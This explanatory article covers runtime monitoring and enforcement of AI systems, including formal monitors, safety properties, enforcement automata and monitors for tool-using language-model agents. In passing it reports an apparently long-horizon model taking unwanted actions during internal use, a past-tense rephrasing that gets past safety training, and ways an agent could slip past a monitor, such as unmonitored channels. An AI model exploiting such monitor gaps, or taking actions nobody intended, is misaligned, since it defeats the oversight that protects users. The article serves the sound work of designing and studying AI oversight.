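# Runtime enforcement of AI system behaviour: mechanisms and overlapping terminology

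## What it means to check and control an AI system while it runs

Runtime enforcement means checking what an AI system does while it operates, and stopping, changing or replacing any action that breaks a stated limit. For example, a car may brake automatically when its driving software heads for a wall, and an office assistant may be able to draft any payment but not execute one above a daily cap. Control engineers, formal-methods researchers, air traffic specialists, machine-learning researchers and software vendors have each built versions of the idea, mostly using their own terms for it. They all face the problem that nobody can fully determine in advance how a learned system will behave.

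### Why testing leaves a gap

An engineer can read the source code of conventional software to see what it will do, derive test cases from the requirements and rerun them after each change. A learned component's behaviour comes from training and, as *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) points out, appears in neither the source code nor the specification. The training data are also necessarily limited, so a driving network that stopped in front of ten thousand walls in training may still fail to recognise the next one. An inspector could not trace that failure to a faulty line of code.

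Tests catch some of these faults but cannot show that none remain. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) extends this limit to most other ways of making learned systems safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, describes an "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour in use, and gives three reasons for it. First, many benchmarks do not measure the ability they claim to measure. Second, good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in deployment. In one experiment, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Third, testers cannot foresee every way a system might fail. For example, rephrasing a harmful request in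 the past tense can get it past a model's safety training.

The gap widens for agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and use tools. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) mapped 262 papers and listed five assumptions of classical testing that suit agents poorly. The same starting state can lead to different actions on different runs. Failures often arise between planner, memory and tools rather than within one of them. Goals such as "use tools safely" are hard to translate into exact input-output requirements. External services, data and people's responses keep changing, and evidence gathered before release goes stale as the agent's memory and software change. The list is their own synthesis, and they acknowledge that detailed evidence from deployed agents is scarce. They still consider ordinary tests useful. A unit test can show whether a payment tool rounds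 currency correctly, though not how often an agent will call it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw it take unwanted actions that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity. The case is weak evidence of how well the monitor works, because OpenAI published no rates and judged the results itself. It is better evidence that pre-deployment tests can miss failures that appear in use.

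A runtime mechanism examines a system's run as it happens. A mathematical proof made beforehand often concerns a model of the system, and Leucker's *Teaching Runtime Verification* explains that the implementation may behave slightly differently. A runtime check does not depend on the model matching the implementation, but it gives no information about runs that never happened. Testing therefore remains useful. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes how tests locate the conditions in which a learned controller becomes unreliable, and how engineers use those findings to calibrate the monitor.

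### Two examples and the basic terms

For example, a car's learned driving software might be steering it towards a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rule is that the car must never touch the wall. Its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. A car at speed *v* with braking deceleration *b* needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop, so this one needs 25 metres.

The other example is a language-model assistant that reads its user's mailbox, sends emails and makes payments. Companies already connect agents to email and finance systems, and a security executive quoted in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* warns that an agent sometimes takes "an action nobody intended". The assistant has three rules: it must not send private data to unapproved recipients, pay out more than €1,000 a day, or send anything after the user revokes its access.

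The driving software and the assistant are the monitored systems, and the rules that state how they should behave form the specification. A trace is the sequence of events or states recorded so far in a run, such as the car's positions, speeds and brake commands, or the assistant's log of messages read, emails sent and sums paid. Some rules can only be checked against a trace. Suppose the assistant pays €400, then €350, then €300 on the same day. Each payment is far below the cap, but the last one takes the total to €1,050, which exceeds it. A check applied to each payment separately would pass all three.

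To enforce the rule on private data, the trace must also record where the data came from, because the text of an email does not show whether a figure in it came from a confidential file. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a study that replays recorded agent behaviour against formal rules, treats trustworthy records of origin as a prerequisite for enforcing any rule that depends on history.

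All four rules are safety properties. Informally, as Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, put it, a safety property stipulates that some "bad thing" does not happen during execution. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, gives the exact version. Let *L* be the set of infinite traces that obey the rule. Then *L* is a safety property if every trace σ outside *L* has some finite point *k* such that

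σ[1..*k*] · ρ ∉ *L* for every infinite continuation ρ.

The first *k* events are a "bad prefix", meaning that no later event can undo the violation. With the payment cap, the bad prefix ends at the €300 payment. A refund an hour later makes no difference, because the rule limits outgoing payments. In contrast, no finite trace can prove a violation of the rule "The assistant eventually answers every email", because an answer may still come however long a message has waited.

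A monitor that waited for the bad prefix to complete would protect the car poorly. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, ten metres from the wall, has broken no rule, but even with full braking it would hit the wall at about 15 metres per second. Könighofer and colleagues criticise traditional enforcement research because its methods change behaviour only once the trace would start to violate the specification, which may be too late for a learning system. The car's monitor therefore has to account for what can still happen. The assistant is easier to protect because a payment order passes through software before any money moves, and a check at that point can refuse the order that would complete the bad prefix.

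### The loop of monitor, decision and fallback

*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a NASA memorandum on civil aviation, diagrams a basic arrangement that recurs, with variations, across the fields. In the car, an input check makes sure that the monitor and the fallback receive the right camera images and radar distances, and that these are valid. The driving software computes a proposed action, such as continuing to accelerate. The monitor observes the run and issues a verdict, in this case that the proposed action is unsafe at the current distance and speed. Decision logic turns the verdict into an intervention, which in NASA's diagram means disconnecting the complex function, here the driving software, and switching to the fallback. The fallback is a simple, trusted braking routine that stops the car. It does not have to be able to drive anywhere, since Brat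 and Pai allow a backup to deliver a reduced level of service as long as it is safe.

Besides proposed actions, the monitor can check inputs (a radar distance that jumps by 30 metres between two readings), internal states (a planning module in a mode it should never enter) or the system's interaction with its surroundings (the shrinking gap to the wall). It can also intervene in stages. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which Brat and Pai cite as a success on military aircraft, alerts the pilot to an imminent ground impact and takes control only if the pilot does not respond. This system overrules a human, which shows that the arrangement long predates worries about machine learning.

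For the assistant the loop is the same, but the fallback is much weaker. A car stopped in front of a wall is usually safe, but an assistant stopped partway through a series of transactions may not leave the user safe. The decision logic can alert the owner, block a payment, strip an attachment from an email, save the message as a draft, hand the decision to the user or shut off access altogether, but none of these completes the task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that blocking unsafe individual actions does not automatically ensure that the task is completed safely. If the assistant pays a €700 deposit on a conference room and the cap then blocks the €500 balance, the user may lose the deposit even though the assistant followed every rule.

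A practitioner interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) objected to the whole approach, saying that "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor". The objection is fair when the monitor has to solve the same problem as the model, as it nearly does when recognising private data in free text. It is much weaker when checking an action is easier than performing it. For example, comparing a distance with the stopping distance *v*²/2*b* takes one line of arithmetic, which is far simpler than driving. The same study found that practitioners struggle to identify suitable conditions to monitor, partly because the relation between a model's confidence and its correctness is unclear.

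Even the one line of arithmetic needs an accurate distance. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), describe the temptation to place the monitor inside the complex function and give it pre-processed data instead of raw inputs. In the car, the monitor could then get its distance from the same learned vision module that overlooked the wall, and both would fail together. The pre-processing would need the same level of assurance as the monitor, which removes much of the benefit of using a small, trusted part to check a large, untrusted one.

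A monitor can make two kinds of error. A miss is a violating action that the monitor lets through, such as an email that paraphrases a confidential file closely enough to reveal its contents but loosely enough to escape detection. A false block is a compliant action that the monitor stops or alters, as when the car brakes hard for a cloud of steam or the assistant withholds a legitimate payment because the monitor counted a cancelled one. When violations are rare, false blocks can outnumber correct ones even if the monitor wrongly blocks only a small share of compliant actions. Suppose the assistant takes 10,000 actions in a month, 20 of them violations, and its monitor misses 10 per cent of the violations and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the other actions. The monitor stops 18 violations, lets 2 through and blocks about 100 legitimate actions, so roughly five out of six blocks are mistakes.

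Whether false warnings are acceptable depends on the harm at stake. Brat and Pai accept that more of them may be tolerable when a monitor is more safety-critical. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards deliberately conservative, let users resume a session after a false trigger, and kept tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

### Monitoring, verification and assurance

The literature, Brat and Pai remark, conventionally uses "runtime monitoring", "runtime verification" and "runtime assurance" interchangeably. They give each a meaning of its own:

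- Runtime monitoring is the observation of an executing system, its functions or its environment.
- Runtime verification is a specialised form of monitoring in which the monitor's response results from a verification procedure applied to its inputs during operation.
- Runtime assurance combines runtime monitoring with one or more functions that the monitoring triggers, such as recovery, failover, a warning alarm or shutdown.

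A device that records a car's distance from a wall does runtime monitoring. If it also evaluates the formula "the distance always exceeds the braking distance" and returns true or false, it does runtime verification. If that result controls the brakes, the system provides runtime assurance. NASA's definition of runtime assurance also includes a system that only sounds a buzzer, although nothing prevents the collision if nobody reacts. Runtime enforcement is stricter because it requires changing the behaviour so that it meets the specification.

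Brat and Pai depart from their own first distinction, saying that they generally treat monitoring and verification as synonyms. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) defines runtime monitoring as determining whether a system satisfies pre-determined specifications, which is close to NASA's runtime verification. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* equates "runtime assurance mechanisms" with "safety monitors", a name that leaves out the triggered response. The confusion is old, and runtime verification alone has gone by several names, according to the primer *Introduction to Runtime Verification*. A buyer cannot tell from the phrase "runtime monitoring" whether a product can stop anything.

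### Six questions for comparing mechanisms

Because a mechanism's name says little about what it does, it is safer to compare mechanisms by their function. Six questions help distinguish them, and they are answered here for an emergency brake in the car and a check on the assistant's outgoing actions.

| Question | Emergency brake | Check on emails and payments |
|---|---|---|
| What does it observe? | Distance and speed | Proposed actions, the log of past ones, the origin of data, the state of access |
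| What standard does it apply? | Enough room left to stop | The three rules |
| When does it decide? | Continuously, before the last point at which braking still works | Before each email or payment goes out |
| What can it change? | It replaces the driving command with full braking | It blocks, alters or holds the action, or asks the user |
| How independent is it? | Fully only with its own sensor, processor and power | Fully only if the assistant cannot edit the log, the rules or the check |
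| What does it guarantee, and under which assumptions? | No contact with a stationary wall, given true readings and working brakes | No payment above the cap, given that every payment passes through it |

The two examples differ in how much time is available for a check. Könighofer and colleagues stress that an enforcer in a physical setting cannot pause the environment while it computes a response. The car travels two metres in every tenth of a second that the monitor takes to respond, whereas an email can usually wait a minute for a slower check or for a person to review it. For the assistant, the difficulty lies more in defining the standard. "Enough room to stop" can be expressed as a number, but "private" needs a definition before any mechanism can apply it, and a stronger mechanism cannot make up for a vague definition.

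The guarantee can fail even when the monitor works correctly. The 25-metre figure assumes that the brakes can slow the car at 8 metres per second squared. On ice that allows only 2, the same car needs 100 metres to stop, so a system that brakes only at 25 metres will work as designed and the car will still hit the wall. Similarly, the payment cap no longer holds if someone gives the assistant a second card that the check does not cover.

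## Runtime verification: deciding whether a rule has been broken

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* treats runtime verification as a word problem. The rule defines a set of permitted event sequences, and the monitor decides whether the observed sequence belongs to that set. Model checking, a way of proving a system correct before use, has to show that every possible run belongs to the set, so it needs a precise model of the system. A monitor needs only the events, so engineers can attach one to a learned component whose inner workings nobody can interpret. It can check events as they happen (online) or from a log afterwards (offline), but offline checking cannot prevent a violation in the run being checked.

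### Building the monitor

Everyday wording is too loose for a machine to check, so someone first has to write the rule in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. A common choice is linear temporal logic (LTL). Besides "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "if, then" (→), it has operators such as these:

- G *p*: *p* holds at every step from now on.
- F *p*: *p* holds now or at some later step.
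- *p* U *q*: *q* holds now or at some later step, and *p* holds at every step before that.

On a trace of payments with one event per step, two rules for the assistant become:

- Nothing sent after revocation: G(revoke → G ¬pay)
- Every payment is eventually confirmed: G(pay → F confirm)

Bauer and colleagues give a procedure that automatically turns such a formula into a monitor. It translates the formula and its negation into two automata, machines that move between a finite number of states as they read events. One accepts every infinite run that obeys the rule, and the other accepts every infinite run that breaks it. In each automaton, the procedure keeps only the states from which some accepted run is still possible. It then makes both automata deterministic, combines them into a single machine and reduces it to the smallest equivalent one.

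For a finite trace *u*, the finished monitor returns one of three verdicts:

- satisfied, if *u* followed by any infinite continuation obeys the rule;
- violated, if *u* followed by any infinite continuation breaks the rule;
- inconclusive, if some continuations obey it and others break it.

For the revocation rule, the automaton of obedient runs has two states, "access active" and "access revoked". The second has no transition for a payment. If a payment arrives in that state, no continuation can obey the rule, so the monitor moves to a third state, which returns "violated" and which it never leaves. The first two states both return "inconclusive".

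| Step | Event | Nothing sent after revocation | Every payment eventually confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment of €200 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 2 | Confirmation | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 3 | Payment of €150 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 4 | User revokes access | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 5 | Payment of €90 | Violated | Inconclusive |
| 6 | Confirmation | Violated | Inconclusive |

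The revocation monitor can never return "satisfied", because at any point the user might still revoke access and the assistant might still pay. A monitor for "no payment until the user approves the budget" (¬pay U approve) can return "satisfied" once the user approves the budget, provided no payment came first. Bauer and colleagues use a rule of the same form for a C++ program that must not start a thread before it has finished initialising. They argue that a monitor with only two verdicts would mislead its users, who need to know whether a rule is settled or only unbroken so far. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) explains that a monitor can safely give a final verdict only if that verdict will never change.

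Two of the translation steps can each enlarge the machine exponentially, so in the worst case a formula of length *n* leads to a monitor with about 2^(2^*n*) states. Bauer and colleagues found that this matters little in practice. For 54 formulas from a public collection of real specifications, the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula. The worst case is much worse for concurrent systems, where independent events, such as entries from a mail server and a bank, can arrive in either order and a monitor may have to treat both orders alike. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) shows that, for a logic designed for such runs, the size of the monitor can exceed any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

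### Which rules a monitor can decide

A monitor can never reach a final verdict on the confirmation rule, however long the trace grows. As with the rule about answering every email, it can't declare a violation, because a missing confirmation may still come. It also can't declare the rule satisfied, because the assistant might make another payment that the bank never confirms. Bauer and colleagues make the same argument about GF*p*, "*p* happens infinitely often". They call a finite trace an "ugly prefix" if no later events can lead to a final verdict, and a rule monitorable if it has no ugly prefix.

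Unmonitorable rules are common. Of the 97 usable LTL formulas in the public collection, 43 produced a monitor with a single state that always returned "inconclusive" (a later passage of the same paper gives the number as 44).

Every safety property is monitorable, because every violation shows up at a finite point. Every rule whose fulfilment always shows up at a finite point, such as "the assistant eventually sends the report", is also monitorable. Some monitorable rules belong to neither group, and for these the absence of an alarm is harder to interpret. If a monitor for a safety property never returns "violated" over an infinite run, the run obeys the rule. Bauer and colleagues show that this inference fails for ((*p* ∨ *q*) U *r*) ∨ G*p*. An endless series of *p* obeys that rule and an endless series of *q* breaks it, but the monitor returns "inconclusive" throughout both.

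The simplest way to fix the confirmation rule is to add a deadline. "Every payment is confirmed within 24 hours" is a safety property, and the monitor can report a violation once 24 hours have passed without a confirmation. The monitor needs a clock as well as a list of events, and Bauer and colleagues extend their construction to a timed logic to handle such deadlines. The deadline also changes the rule, since a confirmation after 25 hours now counts as a failure.

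Another approach is to make the inconclusive verdict more informative. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart split it into "possibly violated" and "possibly satisfied". On the payment trace, the confirmation rule would be possibly violated after step 3, while a payment is waiting, and possibly satisfied after step 6. The verdict at step 6 reveals a fault in the formula, which accepts one confirmation for two waiting payments because it does not match each confirmation to a payment. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2018) uses a robust semantics with more than two truth values, which makes all the formulas in the collection monitorable, although some other formulas stop being monitorable. Neither method can establish from a finite trace that a confirmation will never come.

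### When the verdict comes too late

A monitor built this way reports a violation at the first event after which no continuation can obey the rule. For the car, that is too late, because the rule G ¬contact contains no information about brakes. If the trace ends with the car one centimetre from the wall at full speed, the logic allows a continuation in which the car stands still, so the monitor reports a violation only on contact.

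Könighofer and colleagues attribute this delay to methods that judge only the trace and ignore how the system and its environment interact. They consider this reasonable for most applications, where it rarely matters whether the environment could in theory force a violation, but risky for self-learning systems. They point to game-based methods, which treat the run as a contest between the system and its environment and consider what the environment could do next. These methods suit settings in which the environment's capabilities are known. For example, it is much easier to specify how a car brakes than to list everything a stranger might put in an email.

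Predictive monitors are designed to give earlier verdicts. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), a research vision paper, describes predictive techniques that detect violations of temporal rules sooner, and proposes that language models could help with the prediction. One way to predict is to give the monitor a model of the system, so that it checks only continuations the system could produce. With the laws of motion added, the car's monitor can return "violated" ten metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, about half a second before contact. This is still too late to prevent the collision, because the verdict means that no possible continuation avoids the wall. To prevent it, the monitor has to respond to the risk of a violation by warning while a safe continuation still exists.

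Wang (2025), in *ProbGuard*, estimates that risk from experience. The method groups an agent's situations into a limited number of states and learns from past traces how often each state leads to each other state. The result is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The probability of staying safe from state *s* then follows from the states that can come next:

*P*(safe from *s*) = Σ *P*(*s* → *s′*) · *P*(safe from *s′*)

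Suppose the assistant has read an invoice from an unknown sender. In 80 per cent of past runs it then asked the user, which was always safe, and in 20 per cent it paid directly, which was safe 70 per cent of the time. The probability of staying safe is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. If the user has set a threshold of 0.95, the monitor intervenes, although nothing has gone wrong and 94 out of 100 such runs would have ended safely. A lower threshold would reduce these false blocks but let more violations through. The estimate also assumes that future runs will resemble the recorded ones, which is doubtful after a software update or when an attacker tries something new. Wang evaluated the method on autonomous driving and household agents.

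*Toward Safe LLM Agents* makes a related criticism of temporal logic, that its yes-or-no verdicts are poorly suited to systems with random behaviour. This criticism applies more to predicting what an agent will do next than to checking a finished run, which either contains a payment after revocation or does not. The same survey describes signal temporal logic, a version for continuous measurements that also reports by how much a rule holds. For the rule "the distance always exceeds the stopping distance", a car travelling at 20 metres per second with a stopping distance of 25 metres has a margin of 15 metres when it is 40 metres from the wall. A shrinking margin gives a warning without learned probabilities, but only for rules about quantities that sensors can measure.

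### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Machine-learning researchers often use "runtime monitor" in a different sense, to mean a tool that estimates whether a model's current input is unfamiliar or its current output unreliable. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys such monitors for perception, the part of a system that interprets camera images and other sensor data. These monitors may examine the input, the network's internal activity or its output.

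These monitors often have no formal rule behind them because nobody knows how to write one. Ferreira and colleagues contrast two cases. "The robot must not collide with a human" is easy to check by comparing the braking distance with a laser reading of the distance to the nearest obstacle. But if an emergency brake should stop a car for pedestrians and only slow it down for other vehicles, the rule depends on what the obstacle is, which the laser does not show. A camera image contains that information, but no formula over its pixels defines a pedestrian. Stopping for every object would avoid the problem, but the car would hardly move.

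A detector of unfamiliar inputs therefore checks whether an input differs from the training data, which does not always indicate whether the model's output is wrong. A model whose training categories did not include dogs cannot correctly label a dog crossing the road. A pedestrian in winter clothes may also be unfamiliar to a model trained in summer, but the model may still recognise the person. Models also make errors on familiar inputs. The best image classifier that Ferreira and colleagues cite mislabelled about 9 per cent of the images in a standard test set, which researchers assume to resemble the training data. Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by how well they detect wrong predictions.

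Könighofer and colleagues add that some unfamiliar inputs go undetected because the network's predictions vary little. A car can still use such a detector alongside a formal monitor. Engineers could treat the detector's alarm as an event and write the rule "after an alarm, the car slows down within one second". The monitor can check that rule exactly, but it cannot compensate when the detector fails to raise an alarm.

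### Monitoring language-model agents

An agent's tool calls form a trace that a monitor can read without access to the model's reasoning. Many rules for agents depend only on what has happened so far, such as "no payment without an earlier approval", so the monitor can determine at each call whether the rule has been broken. In an overview of formal methods for fact-checking, *SoK* (2026) describes TemporalGuard, which does this for conversations by converting messages into true-or-false statements and checking past-time rules over them. Simple past-time logic cannot express counts, so a limit on the error rate over the last 100 messages needs a more expressive language.

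Linking an approval to the right payment also needs a richer language with variables for payees and amounts. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* used metric first-order temporal logic, which has such variables and time limits, and tested it on recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC, two collections of attacks on agents. Five general rules required earlier approval for destructive actions, payments, data exports and similar steps. On runs by the model GPT-4o, they flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs. On STAC they flagged 347 of 483 attack chains, and three independently built monitoring programs agreed on exactly those 347, so the weakness lay in the rules and the records. AgentDojo gives the agent one user message at the start and no chance to ask for approval later, so every risky action broke the rule automatically,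 and a simple list of forbidden words would have produced the same verdicts.

A rule that used the history flagged a bank transfer only if the payee had never appeared in earlier account data. Compared with a rule that flagged every transfer, it reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless banking runs, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent.

The same replay measured how early the alarms of the five general rules came. In the successful AgentDojo attacks, 52.4 per cent of runs triggered an alarm before the final harmful call, 17.7 per cent only at that call, and 29.9 per cent never. When an alarm came early, the median lead was one tool call. In STAC, whose attacks save the harmful step for last, only 11.8 per cent of chains triggered an earlier alarm and 61.5 per cent triggered one at the harmful call. A monitor that can hold a call until it has a verdict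 would be far more useful there than one that reads the log a moment later. The AgentDojo figure for early alarms probably overstates how well the method works, since the rules also fired on many harmless tasks and some alarms may have been unrelated to the attack. No agent ran during the study, so the results do not show how an agent would react to being stopped.

Some rules cover more than the order and timing of events. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), written for military staff work, adds rules about where data may go and what a text may contain. A file may sit in a folder on a server in a restricted network, and someone may move any of these during the run. The paper shows that a first-order temporal rule cannot in general express such chains of containment, so it uses separate monitoring specifications for location,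 time and text and combines their verdicts.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, October 2026) takes the combination further with AgenticRV, a software layer that works with monitors of any type. Its connectors attach to LangGraph, a library for agent workflows; the Model Context Protocol, which links models to tools; and Agent2Agent, which links agents to one another. The connectors convert activity into a common event format, and each monitor receives only the fields it needs. AgenticRV translates the monitors' verdicts into "permit", "reject", "inconclusive" or "error", and a policy determines the response. AgenticRV can block an operation only where a connector holds it before execution, and can only observe elsewhere.

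Ferrando tested it on a workflow that repairs faults in a computer system and reports on them. A temporal monitor allowed a repair only if approval had been given within the last six steps and a backup made within the last three. It also blocked reports marked as secret. A second monitor, an ordinary program, checked each report's destination and searched its text for a particular secret string. The seven scripted scenarios contained 34 tool calls, six of them unsafe. Each monitor alone let two unsafe calls through, but together they stopped all six and blocked none of the safe calls.

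A further test showed that a monitor's accuracy depends on the information it receives. The rule was that a report on an incident needs approval for that same incident. When Ferrando removed the incident labels from the events, the monitor allowed a report on one incident after an approval for another. When the monitor received the tool requests but not the approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports. He proves that if two histories look identical to a monitor but require different verdicts, no monitor that receives the same information can judge both correctly.

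The tests show that the parts work together, but provide little evidence about safety in use. Ferrando wrote the scenarios and the rules himself, and the main experiments involved no language model. He ran four further scenarios with a small model, once each. He did not compare AgenticRV with existing guardrails. In his timing tests, the first monitor added about 0.3 milliseconds per tool call, but the monitors in these tests did no real checking.

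His distinction between an attempt and its effect matters for any monitor that can block actions. Suppose the assistant has paid €750 today and tries to pay another €300, which the monitor blocks because the total would exceed the €1,000 cap. If the trace records attempts, the total is now €1,050, so the monitor is in its permanent violated state and will also block a harmless €100 payment. If the trace records only money that has left the account, the total is still €750 and the €100 payment is allowed. Clearing the monitor's memory after each block would be unsafe, because the assistant could then spend the whole cap again.

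## Runtime enforcement: which rules can be imposed

An enforcer sits between a monitored system and the outside world and determines which of the system's proposed actions take effect. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, technical report 2003, journal article 2005) sets two requirements for an enforcer. Soundness means that every run that reaches the outside world obeys the rule, whatever the system proposed. Transparency means that a run that already obeys the rule keeps its meaning. A sound enforcer therefore has no misses, and a transparent one makes no false blocks as long as the system's proposals comply.

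Soundness alone is easy to achieve. An assistant that cannot send any email or payment will never leak data, exceed its cap or act after its user revokes access. Ligatti and colleagues use the term "conservative" for enforcement that must be sound but need not be transparent. They point out that a monitor can achieve it by always producing the same output, or none, whatever the program does. Schneider also arrives at this extreme in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), where he argues that forbidding additional runs never breaks a safety property, so a monitor for a stricter rule also enforces the looser one, and the strictest rule permits no runs.

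Even blocking every action is sound only for rules that an idle system obeys. For example, it would break the rule "the assistant sends a report every morning". Ligatti and colleagues exclude such rules by assuming that a program that has done nothing has not broken any rule.

### Monitors that can only halt a program

Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break the rule. Firewalls and the security kernels of operating systems work this way. Such a monitor knows only the steps so far. It does not know what the program will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider derives three conditions from this:

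- The rule must judge each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- If the beginning of a run is unacceptable, every continuation must be unacceptable too, because the program might stop at that point.
- Every unacceptable run must become unacceptable after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never have an occasion to act.

Only safety properties meet all three conditions, so a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce nothing else.

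The first condition excludes the strictest form of the privacy rule. Whether an email reveals anything about a confidential figure depends partly on what the assistant would have written if the figure had been different, which a single run cannot show. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent such information flow actually enforce a stronger rule that implies it. One possible rule is "no email after opening a confidential file", which would also block an unrelated email about lunch.

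The other conditions rule out guarantees that something will happen. In Schneider's example of online trade, once a customer has paid, a monitor can block everything the seller tries to do except deliver. It cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting altogether.

Schneider describes these monitors as security automata, which closely resemble the two-state monitor for "nothing sent after revocation". Schneider's mechanism checks each step against the automaton before the program takes it, and terminates the program if no transition matches, rather than only reporting the violation. Several automata can run side by side to enforce all their rules, so the assistant's three rules do not have to fit into one automaton.

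The mechanism must receive every relevant step, and the program must not be able to alter the automaton. The first requirement is harder to meet than it looks because, as Schneider warns, a program may have many ways to send a message. The assistant, for example, could send one by attaching a note to a calendar invitation.

The monitor must also be able to stop whatever produces the violation, so some safety properties are unenforceable. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. The monitor cannot enforce this rule because it cannot stop time from passing. It can enforce a limit counted in program steps, because halting the program also stops the count.

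*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turns this into a general condition. It divides events into those that an enforcer can prevent and those that it can only observe. A rule is enforceable only if every violation traces back to an event that the enforcer can prevent. An enforcer can impose "no login for three time units after a failure", because it can observe the failure and the clock and then refuse logins. It cannot impose "every request is followed by a delivery within three time units", because it cannot prevent the clock tick that completes the violation.

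By this test, the revocation rule is enforceable because the enforcer can block the email or payment that would follow, even though it cannot stop the user from revoking access. The rule "Every payment is confirmed within 24 hours" is not enforceable once a payment has gone out, because the enforcer controls neither the clock nor the bank. A monitor can still decide whether the rule holds. The enforcer can only observe contact with the wall, so an enforceable version of the car's rule has to limit the commands to the engine and brakes while the car can still stop.

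### The payment cap, step by step

Let *s* be the total that the assistant has paid out today. When it proposes a payment of *v* euros, the enforcer allows the payment if *s* + *v* ≤ 1,000 and otherwise blocks it. Suppose the assistant proposes payments of €400, €500, €200 and €100:

| Proposed payment | Paid so far | Total if it goes through | Decision | Paid afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €400 | €0 | €400 | Allow | €400 |
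| €500 | €400 | €900 | Allow | €900 |
| €200 | €900 | €1,100 | Block | €900 |
| €100 | €900 | €1,000 | Allow | €1,000 |

The enforcer is sound because the total starts at zero, no allowed payment takes it above €1,000 and a blocked payment leaves it unchanged. It is also transparent because it never intervenes when a day's proposed payments together stay within the cap. Payments are never negative, so every partial total stays within the cap too.

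A monitor that could only halt the assistant would stop it at the €200 proposal, and the €100 payment would never go out. That monitor is also sound and transparent, because transparency applies only to runs that comply as a whole, and this run does not comply, since its four proposals add up to €1,200. Two enforcers can therefore both be sound and transparent and still differ in how much useful work they allow.

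The order of the proposals matters too. If the €200 payment had come second, the enforcer would have allowed it and blocked the €500 payment, for a daily total of €700. The rule doesn't specify which payment is more important.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

Ligatti and colleagues studied what a monitor gains when it can do more than halt a program. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both. In one example, an edit automaton supervises a market where customers must pay for the apples they take. It holds back the first half of each transaction and releases "take" and "pay" together once it has seen both. If a customer takes apples and then does anything other than pay, it issues a warning and cancels the transaction.

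An edit automaton can enforce "every payment is eventually confirmed" in the same way. It withholds each payment until a confirmation arrives, then releases both. If no confirmation comes, it never releases the payment, so the rule still holds. The rule is not a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce it.

A gate that must decide before an irreversible payment cannot enforce this rule either, as *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows. Suppose the assistant proposes a payment. In one possible run a confirmation follows, so transparency requires the gate to allow the payment. In another, no confirmation ever follows. The two runs look identical when the gate has to decide, so it allows the payment in both, and in the second the money has gone and the rule is broken. Blocking the payment would be sound, but it would also stop the compliant run.

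Holding a payment until it is confirmed works only if the confirmation can arrive before the payment is made. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker acknowledge this problem for email in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). A monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. Likewise, a bank will not confirm a payment it has not received, so an enforcer waiting for the bank's receipt would hold the payment forever. It could instead wait for the user to approve the order.

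Payments that overlap cause another difficulty. The 2005 paper covers runs that never end and shows that edit automata can enforce "renewal" properties. For these, an endless run obeys the rule exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. The simple confirmation rule qualifies because one confirmation settles every waiting payment, which is the fault in the formula noted earlier. Suppose instead that each payment needs its own confirmation, and that the assistant always starts a new payment before the previous one is settled:

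payment 1, payment 2, confirmation 1, payment 3, confirmation 2, payment 4, …

Every payment is eventually confirmed, but after the first payment, at least one is always awaiting confirmation. An automaton that waits until none is outstanding would release nothing. Ligatti and colleagues show this for programs that open and close several resources. Releasing each payment with its confirmation would avoid the blockage, but it changes the order of events, so it is transparent only where the order does not matter.

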